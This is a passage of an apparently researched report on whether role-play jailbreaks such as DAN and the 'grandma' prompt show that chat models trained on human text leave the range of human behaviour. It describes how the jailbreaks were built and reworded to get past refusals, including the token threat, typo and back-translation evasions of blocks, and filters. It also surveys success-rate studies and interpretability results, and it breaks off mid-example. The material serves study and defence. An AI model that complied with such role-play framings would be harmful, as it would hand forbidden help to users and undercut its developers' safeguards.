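# Human-written role-play jailbreaks such as DAN as evidence on whether imitators of humans stay within human behaviour

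## The imitation bound and why the kind of input matters

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which their developers train to refuse certain requests, such as for help making weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway. Some of the best-known jailbreaks are role-play requests that ordinary users wrote in plain language. Among them are DAN, which asks the chatbot to play an AI without rules, and the "grandma" prompt, which asks it to speak as a kindly grandmother.

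These prompts bear on an AI safety claim that this report calls the imitation bound: a system trained to imitate humans will stay within the range of human behaviour. Some researchers hope this is true of language models, which learn mostly from what people have written. If the bound holds, a very capable imitator is about as dangerous as its demonstrators, the people whose behaviour it copies, and people have long experience of living with that level of danger.

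### From base model to chat model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, describes how developers make a chatbot in two phases. In the first, pre-training, they feed the program the opening of a document, such as a book, a news article, a forum thread or some code, and adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns more probability to the words that followed. They repeat this over an enormous collection of text. The product is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, most of it by human writers.

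Predicting text well takes more than grammar. Marks and colleagues point out that a model needs some procedure for multiplying to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28. In another of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants. Marks and colleagues use the word "persona" for a character that a model can voice in this way.

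A base model continues text, and it answers a question only if an answer is what would probably come next. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat the prompt as a condition in the sense of probability theory, so the model predicts the rest of a document given that the document contains those words. They gave GPT-3.5 a bare title promising a full solution to the problem of aligning AI with human aims. The model wrote that no single solution exists, which is roughly what a real article under that title would have said. When they relabelled the document as a technical report from a named research centre, the model produced text announcing a full solution. GPT-3.5 had already gone through further training by then, so this is not clean evidence about base models, but it does show that the kind of document a prompt suggests can greatly change the output.

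The simplest way to get an assistant from a base model is to format the prompt as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, and have the model write the assistant's lines. One early version put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Developers now also train the model on conversations of this form in the second phase, post-training, to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. This produces a chat model, whose refusals come largely from post-training. The assistant is one of many personas the model can produce, but it is the one developers have worked on.

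Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's answers and the developers shift the model toward answers that score well. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is large where the new model gives a high probability to something the base model rated very improbable. A chat model is therefore a predictor of human text that its developers have shifted somewhat toward other goals, while limiting how far it moves. How much it still imitates humans after this training is disputed.

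### The argument from good imitation

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind give the plainest case for the bound. They argue that a very advanced system trained to imitate humans would very likely not gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they had it. A system that took control and accepted extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human and easy to tell apart from one, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate well.

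Much of the argument's force comes from the training objective. A reinforcement learner may learn what people want and still act for its reward, so making it more capable does not make it safer. A more capable imitator copies humans more accurately. A system clever enough to take over the world should also be able to distinguish how humans plan from how a world-conquering optimiser plans, and its training favours the human way. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts catastrophe from an imitator must explain carefully how the copying goes wrong. Most of their paper replies to six attempts to do so, several of which suppose that a goal-seeking subroutine forms inside the imitator and takes control of its output.

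Their conclusion is about human extinction, not rude or harmful answers. People insult each other, lie, and explain to each other how to commit crimes, and a faithful imitator would sometimes do the same. A chatbot that gives out a forbidden recipe therefore does not contradict the paper. It would matter only indirectly, by casting doubt on the premise that advanced imitators imitate well. If a paragraph of ordinary English can push a model into behaving unlike any human, one might worry about what else a stronger model could do under stranger conditions.

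### Four readings of the bound

"Within the range of human behaviour" can mean several things, and a jailbreak may violate the bound under one meaning but not under another. Suppose a hotel forbids its receptionists to give out guests' room numbers, but one human receptionist in fifty does so when a friendly caller asks. A developer trains a system on recordings of thousands of such calls and uses it to answer the hotel's phone.

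On the possibility reading, the system does only what some human would do. It can give out the room number on every call and stay within the bound, because some receptionists would give it out. It breaks the bound only by doing something no receptionist would do, such as reading the whole guest list to a caller who has recited nonsense syllables. This bound offers little protection against everyday harms, but it is close to what the argument about extinction requires, since that argument starts from something no human has ever done.

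The frequency reading is stricter: the system does something about as often as the imitated humans would in the same situation. It should give the number to about one friendly caller in fifty. If it gives the number to forty of the fifty, the bound has failed, even though a human might have given each of those forty answers. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post proposing AI systems that copy households of people working at a computer, uses this standard, under which the systems take actions "with approximately the same probabilities" as the humans. Cohen and Hutter also rely on it when they write that very few humans would accept extinction, which is a claim about frequency. Because the situation must be the same, a system whose caller tells a long story about a surprise birthday visit should be compared with receptionists who heard that story.

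On the norm reading, the system does what a decent person in that role would do. A decent receptionist keeps the number private and perhaps offers to put the call through. One lapse in fifty is now a failure, even though faithful copying would produce exactly that. Imitation can meet this standard only if somebody chooses the demonstrators. *Just Imitate Humans?* specifies households of happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. Nobody screened the writers of the internet in that way. Post-training is largely an attempt to make a model that learned from all kinds of people act as a decent person would in its role.

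Under the capability reading, the only limit is that the system cannot do what is beyond human ability. Giving out the number would not violate this limit, but handling ten thousand calls at once in forty languages would. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, reject this reading because developers train models on almost all written text, so a model can plan with broader knowledge than any single human has. They add that fast search, software tools and quick communication among many copies could take an imitator further beyond human ability.

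### Why the input matters

All of this assumes that the copy is good, and no real copy is exact. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this problem with Paul Christiano, whose plan for safe AI relied on imitations of people. Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a human would be as trustworthy as that human, but he could not tell how fast this assurance fades as the imitation gets worse. He thought a copy of Christiano that differed only in being five IQ points duller would keep most of it. If the copy's outputs were merely close to Christiano's by some numerical measure, he expected the guarantee against hidden, harmful extra behaviour to fail quickly once a clever adversary looked for gaps. Christiano agreed that one cannot rely on perfect imitation.

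The mathematics of training shows where gaps come from. Developers score a predictor, in effect, by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Here P(a) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a, and Q(a) is the probability that the imitator gives to it. A lower score is better. If the demonstrator is a receptionist who never gives out room numbers, and the imitator gives them out on one call in a hundred, the forbidden action has P(a) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. The total is −ln 0.99, about 0.01, which is nearly perfect. If P and Q are swapped, so that the sum is weighted by the imitator's probabilities, the divergence is infinite, because the imitator sometimes does something the demonstrator never does. Cohen and colleagues prove the general point with a similar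 two-outcome case. Training reduces the first divergence but does not limit the second, which is the one the possibility reading needs to be finite.

In familiar situations this may not matter much, since more recordings of ordinary calls will shrink that one in a hundred. But in new situations, Cohen and colleagues argue, a careful predictor has to give real weight to many actions that the demonstrator would never take, because it lacks the evidence to rule them out. More data helps only slowly. They mention that the makers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time. Their theorems describe an idealised predictor, and they worry about a reinforcement learner exploiting the probability left on those actions. But a person or program that searches for inputs on which a model misbehaves is plausibly exploiting the same weakness from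 outside.

One effective way to search for such inputs, the greedy coordinate gradient, uses an optimiser to find a string of characters that stops the model from refusing a forbidden request when added to it. The string is usually gibberish. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) prints an example that is a meaningless mix of English fragments, code and foreign words. No demonstrator ever received such a message, so the training text contains almost nothing about how a person would respond to it.

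This suggests repairing the bound by allowing only humanlike input, meaning text of a kind that people write rather than strings found by a search algorithm. An imitator that copies well on familiar input would then receive only familiar input. *Just Imitate Humans?* comes near this idea when it claims that accurate copies would believe they were real people, provided that their observations kept looking like those the real people had. The rule would enforce a similar condition by screening the input.

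Engineers trying to protect chatbots have built something close to the gate. It uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a piece of text, so gibberish scores higher than fluent prose. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tests a filter that rejects any prompt above a set perplexity. The limit was the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in ordinary wording. The filter caught every attack string that the optimiser had produced, but it let all of AdvBench through, as the choice of limit guaranteed. Because the filter measures only how predictable the wording is, it can let through a harmful request written in plain language.

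The filter has other limits. An attacker with access to the model can make the search favour strings of low perplexity. Innocent prompts can also fail the test, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* lists computer code, web links and mathematics as material that naturally has high perplexity. For the imitation bound, the more serious problem may be that a fluent, grammatical paragraph can describe circumstances that no human has ever been in. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a very improbable prompt could lead a predictive model to infer that something very strange lay behind it, and to continue accordingly. Another approach leaves the input alone and has the imitator hand over to a human whenever it is unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a formal bound for this arrangement.

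### Where role-play comes in

A role-play jailbreak is a prompt that uses a character or a story to get a chat model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. At the hotel, the caller says, "Let's act out a scene in which you are a receptionist with no secrets and I ask you for the room number." The system plays along and reads out the real number. DAN and the grandma prompt work in broadly this way. People wrote them and other people can easily read them, so there is no particular reason to expect a filter against gibberish to stop them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini* predicts that such a filter will work only on prompts that humans cannot interpret.

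Chat models complied anyway, which is why the prompts look like a counterexample to the repair. The gate was meant to restrict the model to inputs on which it copies people well, but these prompts pass the gate and still bring out conduct that the developers had trained away. This fits the argument by Bengio and colleagues that a model trained on every sort of writer tends to take on whichever persona the context evokes, benevolent or not, and that no operator can foresee every context.

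This does not yet show that the models left the human range. A receptionist who reads out the number is outside that range on the norm reading and perhaps on the frequency reading, but not on the possibility reading. It would help to know how many real receptionists would have gone along with the game. One view is that the prompts are a real counterexample, because people wrote the input and the models still did what people in that position would not do. Another is that the models were copying people all along, since human authors routinely write lines for reckless or wicked characters. A more sceptical view is that evidence from chat models cannot settle the question, because post-training has made them something other than imitators of humans.

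## The prompts and how often they worked, 2022 to 2026

Chat models did comply, as all three views assume, but how often depended heavily on the prompt, the model and the month. The success rates people still quote are mostly for models from early 2023.

### DAN and the grandma prompt

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days users were getting past its refusals with fiction. In *A new AI game*, Willison (2022) described a game he was already playing on 4 December, in which the player asks ChatGPT for ideas for crimes, gets a refusal, and then tries to talk the model into giving them anyway. He suggested, for example, asking what evil characters might do in a novel. The opening refusal seemed to make the game harder, because the model treats the earlier conversation as context for what follows.

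DAN, short for "do anything now", appeared about ten days later on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. Sources disagree about who posted it first. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) credits walkerspider, a 22-year-old college student who gave only the name Walker. Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, also traces DAN to Walker, who recalled spending about an hour and a half on testing. Other users were making "evil" versions of ChatGPT, but Walker meant DAN to be neutral. However, *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, credits a user called Seabout with the first instructional guide, on 15 December.

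In one of Walker's conversations, reprinted by the games website Kotaku, the DAN character gives the date as 14 December. This is weak evidence in Walker's favour, since the prompt encouraged the character to give information it had no access to. Both accounts could also be true, if Seabout wrote a guide to what Walker had already shown. Know Your Meme's *Who (or What) Is ChatGPT Dan?* (2023) credits the forum's users as a group.

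In the original prompt, the user asked ChatGPT to pretend to be a second AI, DAN, which had no rules and could do whatever ChatGPT could not. The user also asked it to answer each question twice, once as itself and once as DAN, so an ordinary refusal often appeared right above the answer ChatGPT had refused to give. If DAN began to refuse as well, the user would type a reminder to stay in character. The Washington Post noticed that in one early screenshot, ChatGPT ended its answer as DAN by writing this reminder itself.

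Much of the early output was made up. ChatGPT, playing DAN, named the killers of President Kennedy and gave the exact minute in 2045 when AI would escape human control. Some of the output was nastier, including remarks on Hitler and an answer about how to cause pain.

Within days, some users found that the prompt had stopped working. They suspected that OpenAI had blocked it, which the company would not discuss, and they reworded the prompt and numbered the new versions. According to Know Your Meme, they noticed that certain words in the prompt, such as "inappropriate", made ChatGPT drop the character. A user called SessionGloomy posted the best-known version, DAN 5.0, on 4 February 2023. It added a game in which DAN started with 35 tokens, lost four for every refusal and died on reaching zero. Users could not carry out this threat, but many posted that ChatGPT went back into character when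 they used it. CNBC reported in *ChatGPT’s ‘jailbreak’ tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* that the prompt did not always work. SessionGloomy told Getahun that making it was "just a fun task", partly to see how popular the post would be.

In the grandma prompt, which spread in April 2023, the user asks the chatbot to speak as a late grandmother who used to recount the forbidden information at bedtime, and says how much they miss her. It has no rival AI and no threat. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, treat it as a later variant of DAN and suggest that a story about a dead relative sets a model's training to be helpful and sympathetic against its training to refuse. But the two characters are quite different, since DAN is an imaginary machine defined by its lack of rules, while grandmothers are common in the text that models learn from.

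Screenshots and forum posts show that these prompts worked at least some of the time, but not how often, because people tend to post their successes and not their failures.

### The JailbreakHub survey

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the fullest record of the first year in *Do Anything Now*. For their collection and testing system, JailbreakHub, they gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two public datasets. Based on users' labels, 1,405 were jailbreaks. Three people then classified a sample of 400 by hand and almost always agreed with one another.

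The jailbreaks came from 803 user accounts, and 632 of these shared a jailbreak only once. Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs were responsible for most of the jailbreaks. However, 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for over 100 days, and one Discord user refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

To trace which prompts descended from which, Shen and colleagues counted how many single-character edits would turn one into another, and sorted the 1,405 jailbreaks into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members, and these involved two accounts and lasted 42 days on average. The 11 largest families appeared on seven sources, involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days on average. Shen and colleagues think success explains the difference, since users copy and vary prompts that work and soon forget the others.

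The "Basic" family, made up of the original DAN and its close copies, was the earliest and spread most widely. Its first collected example dates from 8 January 2023, several weeks after press accounts place DAN's origin, so the collection's dates show when a prompt was collected, not when it was invented. The other large families vary the idea by adding a second character who contradicts everything the first one says, setting the request in a fictional world, or demanding every answer in the form of a story.

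Prompts usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Its users had asked each other to keep it off public sites because they thought it would attract notice there. From September 2023, most new jailbreaks appeared on the websites.

The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about one and a half times as many as ordinary shared prompts. They grew longer over the year and were longest in the months when OpenAI released updates. The extra length may not have helped much. Across the prompts Shen and colleagues tested, the correlation between length and success was only 0.16, which could easily be due to chance.

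Shen and colleagues' comparison of meanings matters more for the repair described in section 1. They used a program that places texts with similar meanings close together on a map. Most jailbreaks were next to harmless prompts about games and stories, in which users had asked ChatGPT to play a character. So even a filter that compared meanings, which would be stricter than the gibberish test, would struggle to separate DAN from many innocent requests for role play.

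### Success rates in 2023

For their main experiment, Shen and colleagues took 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted and had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each. They chose five prompts from each of the 11 large families and put every question to the model five times with every prompt, which makes 13 × 30 × 5 × 11 × 5 = 107,250 samples. A response counted as a success only if it answered the question. For example, explaining what a botnet is would not count as answering a question about how to build one.

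The table gives their attack success rates, in per cent, for five chat models. A sixth model, Dolly, answered most of the questions even without a jailbreak.

| Model | Illegal activity, no jailbreak | Illegal activity, average jailbreak | Illegal activity, best jailbreak | All topics, no jailbreak | All topics, average jailbreak | All topics, best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 52 | 100 | 41 | 69 | 100 |
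| GPT-4 | 1 | 54 | 100 | 44 | 69 | 100 |
| PaLM 2 | 13 | 49 | 85 | 53 | 56 | 91 |
| ChatGLM | 11 | 47 | 97 | 60 | 68 | 97 |
| Vicuna | 7 | 53 | 90 | 48 | 66 | 95 |

The figures for all topics understate the prompts' effect because they include things like legal opinions and campaign material, which OpenAI's policy covered but the models often supplied anyway. GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the questions on political lobbying without a jailbreak and 90% with one. Some of the characters led to refusals, as when one turned down a request for campaign emails because writing emails was not that character's purpose. The prompts were much more effective on topics where the models normally refused. GPT-3.5 answered fewer than 1% of questions about fraud without a jailbreak, 63% with an average one, and all of them with the best one.

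The well-known success rates of 95% and above come from the best prompts. Of the 55 prompts Shen and colleagues tested in this experiment, 15 exceeded 95% on GPT-3.5, and five did so on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of those five had been online for more than 240 days. The average jailbreak prompt failed on nearly half the questions about illegal activity. Some obscure prompts worked as well as famous ones. In a sample of 129 prompts from outside the large families, 16 exceeded 95%.

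Users had written most of these prompts for ChatGPT, yet many worked on other companies' models, which had different designs and training data. The prompts are therefore unlikely to have exploited a quirk of one model. However, the experiment had no human comparison, so it cannot show whether the models complied more often than people would have after hearing the same story.

### The November 2023 update

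Shen and colleagues repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate for the large families was 68.5% on the March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version. It fell to 10.3% on the 6 November version, and the best prompt's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 48%.

The rate for plain questions hardly changed over the same period and was 42% in November. By then, a typical jailbreak was much less likely to get an answer than the plain question alone. When Shen and colleagues attached some of the failed prompts to the sum 1 + 1, the model refused to answer that too. They suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves. Their tests cannot show whether this was a separate detector or further training of the model.

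Whatever OpenAI did to block the prompts was fairly easy to get around. Putting random typos into 5% of a prompt's words raised the average success rate to 39%, and translating the prompts into Chinese and back raised it to 34%. With typos in 10% of the words, the best prompt reached 86%. Three prompts from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time with no changes. The block seems to have depended a good deal on exact wording, which is consistent with the history of DAN, which users had been rewording after every setback since December 2022.

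### Empty answers

A model can answer a forbidden question without giving any useful help. In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested a published claim that translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The opening lines of one reply looked like instructions for a weapon, but the full text contained no usable information.

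They blame this kind of result on poor questions and lenient grading, and built a test called StrongREJECT to correct both. It has 313 questions that the major models reliably refuse and that have checkable answers. A language model grades each reply by this formula:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if not, while the other two grades run from 0 to 1. If a chatbot agrees enthusiastically but then offers only vague remarks that earn 0.25 on each of those grades, its score is 0.25, whereas a grader that checked only for refusals would have recorded a complete success.

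Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies to a range of jailbreaks, then compared these ratings with those of automatic graders. The crudest grader, which searches for typical phrases of refusal, overrated the replies by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The StrongREJECT grader's average error in either direction was 0.08. They then used StrongREJECT to score 37 jailbreak methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1. Most methods scored poorly, and only two averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. The strongest relied on a second language model to write or revise the prompt. Trying every method and keeping the best reply to each question still gave scores of 0.95 or more on all three models.

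Besides being graded leniently, the jailbreaks seemed to make the models worse at answering. To separate this effect from the effect on refusals, Souly and colleagues used Dolphin, a model unlikely to refuse because its makers had removed its safety training. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping refusals in ordinary chat models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions, and GPT-4o's marks tended to fall in the same way.

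It is hard to say how much this lowers the 2023 rates. Shen and colleagues required an answer to the question, so their rates should be less inflated than those from a search for refusal phrases. But they still graded each reply only as a success or failure, and some of their questions were poor. Souly and colleagues point to one that asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" without listing any. Souly and colleagues also found that quality fell most with jailbreaks that disguise a request in an odd encoding, which DAN does not do. A rate of 95% in JailbreakHub therefore probably overstates how much useful harmful information users got, but converting it into a StrongREJECT score would require grading the original answers again.

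The quality of the answer is only part of what matters for the imitation bound. A chatbot that agrees to help with a fraud is less dangerous if its advice is useless, but on the norm reading it has still failed.

### Results since 2023

By 2025, jailbreaks copied from forums worked much less reliably. Gasmi and colleagues collected 198 distinct prompts from Discord, Reddit, the code-sharing site GitHub and security forums between January and May of that year. They rewrote each prompt in 71 ways, such as adding a role-play frame, adding an emotional appeal or encoding the text, and sent the results to nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models produced harmful content in 2.0% of attempts, refused in 52.9%, and gave ambiguous or partly compliant responses in 44.9%.

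Role-play framing succeeded in 3.5% of attempts, and emotional manipulation, the approach closest to the grandma prompt, succeeded in 4.9%. A common way of encoding text succeeded in 2.7%. GPT-4.5 had the lowest overall success rate, at 0.6%. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest, at 4.1%, well above earlier Claude models, and role-play framing succeeded on it 8.7% of the time.

This 2% is not directly comparable with the 69% from 2023. Gasmi and colleagues averaged over dozens of rewordings, some of which may have spoiled the prompt, whereas an attacker cares about the wording that works best. The large ambiguous group could also include many partial successes. In their breakdown by estimated risk, which draws on 22,152 tests, the success rates were 11% for low-risk prompts and 17% for moderate-risk ones, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 2%. The study supports the view that most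 shared prompts now fail most of the time, but it probably can't support a more exact claim.

Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LJ-Bench*, come closer to testing DAN itself. They wrote 630 questions about 76 types of crime, drawn mainly from Californian law, and tried up to ten kinds of attack on 16 models. One attack was a version of DAN very close to the December 2022 text, plus a list of apologies, disclaimers and other words the model was not to use.

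Tseng and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with its adjustable safety blocking switched off and graded its answers with StrongREJECT. Answers to plain questions scored about 0.0 overall, but adding DAN to the same questions raised the score to 0.5. So a prompt that was more than a year old when Google released the model could still get fairly useful answers out of it, even under strict grading.

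The DAN character appears to have had an effect beyond that of the list of banned words. Tseng and colleagues attached the same kind of list to three other prompts. One told the model to forget its moral restrictions and another told it to begin with a cheerful agreement, and both scored 0.0. The third, which cast the model as an assistant gathering material for a television crime drama, scored 0.2. However, the prompts differ in other ways too, and this comparison covers only one model.

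Results elsewhere were mixed. Among OpenAI's models, o1 and o3-mini resisted the attacks best and GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted them least. Two small open models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, gave answers that were little more harmful under ready-made prompts such as DAN than under plain questions. But attacks in which a second language model keeps revising the prompt until it works nearly reached the maximum harm score on almost every Gemini and GPT model. Some of the scoring is debatable. Three automatic graders rated the same advice about an anonymous dating profile 1, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

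*LJ-Bench* appeared in 2026, but its models date from early 2025 or before, and the newest models in *PrompTrend* are from May 2025. Neither tests the systems that people use at the end of 2026. The rates from 2023 describe how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their contemporaries responded to these prompts. They are evidence about imitation in those models, but they don't measure the present risk from typing DAN into a chatbot.

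### Filters around the model

Later rates are also harder to interpret because a chatbot is often more than one program. Developers can add a separate filter that checks the user's prompt, the language model's reply or both. If the filter blocks either one, the user sees a refusal or an error, whatever the model wrote or would have written.

Shen and colleagues tested three such filters on GPT-3.5. OpenAI's own moderation tool, which checks replies, lowered the average success rate by 9 percentage points. A filter from the developer Together lowered it by 3 points, and one from the chipmaker Nvidia by 2. Against the most effective prompt, OpenAI's tool lowered the success rate by 43 points. None of the three came close to stopping the jailbreaks altogether, but they were early products.

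In *LJ-Bench*, Tseng and colleagues ran Gemini 1.0 Pro with two of Google's content-blocking settings. The stricter one blocked content judged to have a medium or high probability of being unsafe, and the looser one blocked only high-probability cases. DAN scored 0.3 with the stricter setting and 0.4 with the looser one, while the prompt that asked for a cheerful agreement scored 0.4 and 0.6. The model was the same in both cases, but someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that one version had better safety training.

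The comparison between companies in *PrompTrend* may have a similar weakness. Gasmi and colleagues accessed OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service, which normally applies its own content filter, but accessed Claude directly through Anthropic. Microsoft's filter could explain some of the gap between GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet.

The bound in the argument about imitation concerns what the imitator does. If a filter stops DAN before the prompt reaches the model, the refusal doesn't show how the model would have played the part. A falling success rate in a commercial chatbot could mean that the model has become better at keeping to its role as an assistant, or only that a separate filter now blocks the prompt. To tell these apart, researchers need to run the model with the filters off, as Tseng and colleagues did with Gemini 1.5 Pro, or run an open model on their own computers.

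## The case that the prompts show models leaving the human range

The argument that role-play jailbreaks are a real counterexample has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People wrote the prompts, in ordinary language that other people can read.
2. A person in the assistant's position would refuse the same request, even with the story around it.
3. The model knows that the request is harmful.
4. The model complies anyway.
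5. Therefore, humanlike input does not ensure humanlike conduct.

The JailbreakHub survey supports the claim that models complied with the prompts, at least for the models of 2023. Nobody disputes that people wrote the prompts, though whether DAN counts as ordinary human input is a separate question (section 7). The argument therefore depends mostly on how a person would respond to the prompts and what information the model has.

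### What a person would do

Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, finds it hard to imagine people falling for the grandma prompt, or for a similar one that casts the model as an evil confidant. Developers train chat models to be both helpful and harmless, and Millière thinks these prompts work by setting one aim against the other. People face such conflicts too, as when a supposed colleague, locked out just before a deadline, asks for access to restricted files. A careful employee can stop and consider what might go wrong and whether there is a safer way to help. On Millière's account, a chat model has only its trained tendencies, and the wording of the prompt determines which one it follows.

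Millière does not think people are immune, since con artists succeed often enough, especially with targets who are rushed, stressed or overworked. The paper's evidence comes from research on moral judgement and on workplace deception, and none of it involves people who received DAN. It makes a difference between people and models plausible, but estimating the size of that difference would take measurements of the kind covered in section 6.

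### What the model knows

"Knows" need only mean here that something inside the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Some of the evidence for this is in the output. The original DAN prompt often produced a refusal and the forbidden answer in the same reply. Millière tried the grandma prompt and two others on DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning sometimes included a safety concern, but the model produced the harmful content anyway.

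In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, represent prompts internally. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. They averaged these numbers over 300 harmful prompts and over 300 harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "harmfulness direction". The further a new prompt's numbers lie in that direction, the more they resemble those of the harmful prompts. They used a second direction, measured just after the end of the user's request, to track whether the model was about to refuse.

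Plain harmful requests scored high on both harmfulness and refusal. Successful DAN prompts scored high on harmfulness but low on refusal, which is the combination the argument depends on. Among other attacks, requests that a second language model had reworded scored low on harmfulness, and requests disguised as computer code scored low on both measures. With DAN, both signals were strong once the model had begun its answer, but Chua and colleagues think this was too late to change how the model answered.

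In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the harmfulness direction really has to do with harm. They asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the word for yes. Shifting a model's internal numbers along the harmfulness direction changed its answer about a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction generally did not. They also built a detector that reads the harmfulness signal directly. On one model, it correctly identified 75% of the harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter.

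Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that successful jailbreaks, including the evil confidant, lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the older open models they studied. But the size of the drop did not predict how well a prompt worked. On Qwen 1.5 14B, the evil confidant succeeded about 96% of the time with a comparatively small drop.

The two teams may disagree partly because of where they measured. A model processes text in a series of layers, and Ball and colleagues used the middle ones. Chua and colleagues found that in Llama the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly merge around the middle layers and separate only later, so a fall in "harmfulness" there could partly be a fall in refusal. On balance, the evidence that the model still represents the request as harmful is fairly good for DAN in two small models and weaker for jailbreaks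 in general. None of these studies covers GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models on which the best-known success rates were measured.

### A narrow stand-in for the rule

A February 2026 forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, offers an explanation for why training to refuse might not be enough even if a model does register the harm. Inner misalignment means that a model trained to behave well has learned some other aim, which matches the intended one during training and departs from it when conditions change. Alignment by default is the more hopeful view that capable models will pick up human values easily, because those values appear throughout their training text.

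The post uses jailbreaks as a test between the two. It considers only flagrant requests, such as for a nerve agent recipe. No developer's rater would have marked such a recipe as good, so the training signal was correct. The rule against helping people cause serious harm is simple, common in the training text and heavily reinforced afterwards, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make models follow it. If values were easy to learn, this one should have been among the easiest, yet users keep finding ways round it. The post concludes that safety training taught the models narrow proxies for the rule, which produce the right refusals on requests like those in training but fail on others.

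The post's examples include DAN, translating the request into Zulu, putting it in the past tense and hiding it in a data file. The post calls these "cheap tricks" because anyone who understands the rule can see that a recipe for poison is just as harmful in Zulu.

Some independent evidence supports the idea of a stand-in. Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes refuse requests that their own internal signal classes as harmless, as one would expect if refusal depended partly on surface features. Millière notes that training a model to refuse questions about bombs usually carries over to questions about missiles but not to an unfamiliar kind of story. A commenter on the post observes that paraphrasing a carefully tuned jailbreak tends to weaken it considerably, and it is hard to see why a paraphrase would matter so much to a person who had understood the request.

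Some of these tricks are weaker evidence than others, though. Souly and colleagues found that translating requests into Scots Gaelic mostly produced useless answers, so a high reported success rate for that trick may mean little. DAN is also an awkward example of a change of wording because it changes who is supposed to be speaking, so one can reply that DAN is just another character (section 4).

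### From alignment to imitation

The post is about alignment and does not mention the imitation bound. It compares a model with a rule its developers wanted it to follow, whereas the bound compares a model with people, who break rules. In the hotel example from section 1, a system that gives out room numbers as often as the human receptionists do imitates them perfectly but breaks the hotel's policy. Following the policy by never giving out room numbers would make it a slightly worse imitation.

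The post's argument needs two more claims to reach a conclusion about imitation. The first is that the demonstrators, if put in the assistant's place and given the same prompt, would always or nearly always refuse. The post comes close to this when it says that any human would see through the tricks, but someone can recognise a harmful request without declining it. The second is that the chat model was imitating those people in the first place. Its refusals come largely from post-training, so a failure to refuse could be a failure of that training rather than of imitation. Section 5 discusses this objection.

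### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people work as online assistants under the same rules as a chatbot. Each receives the DAN prompt followed by a request for help with a fraud, and 2 of them help. The chatbot receives the same messages 100 times and helps 95 times.

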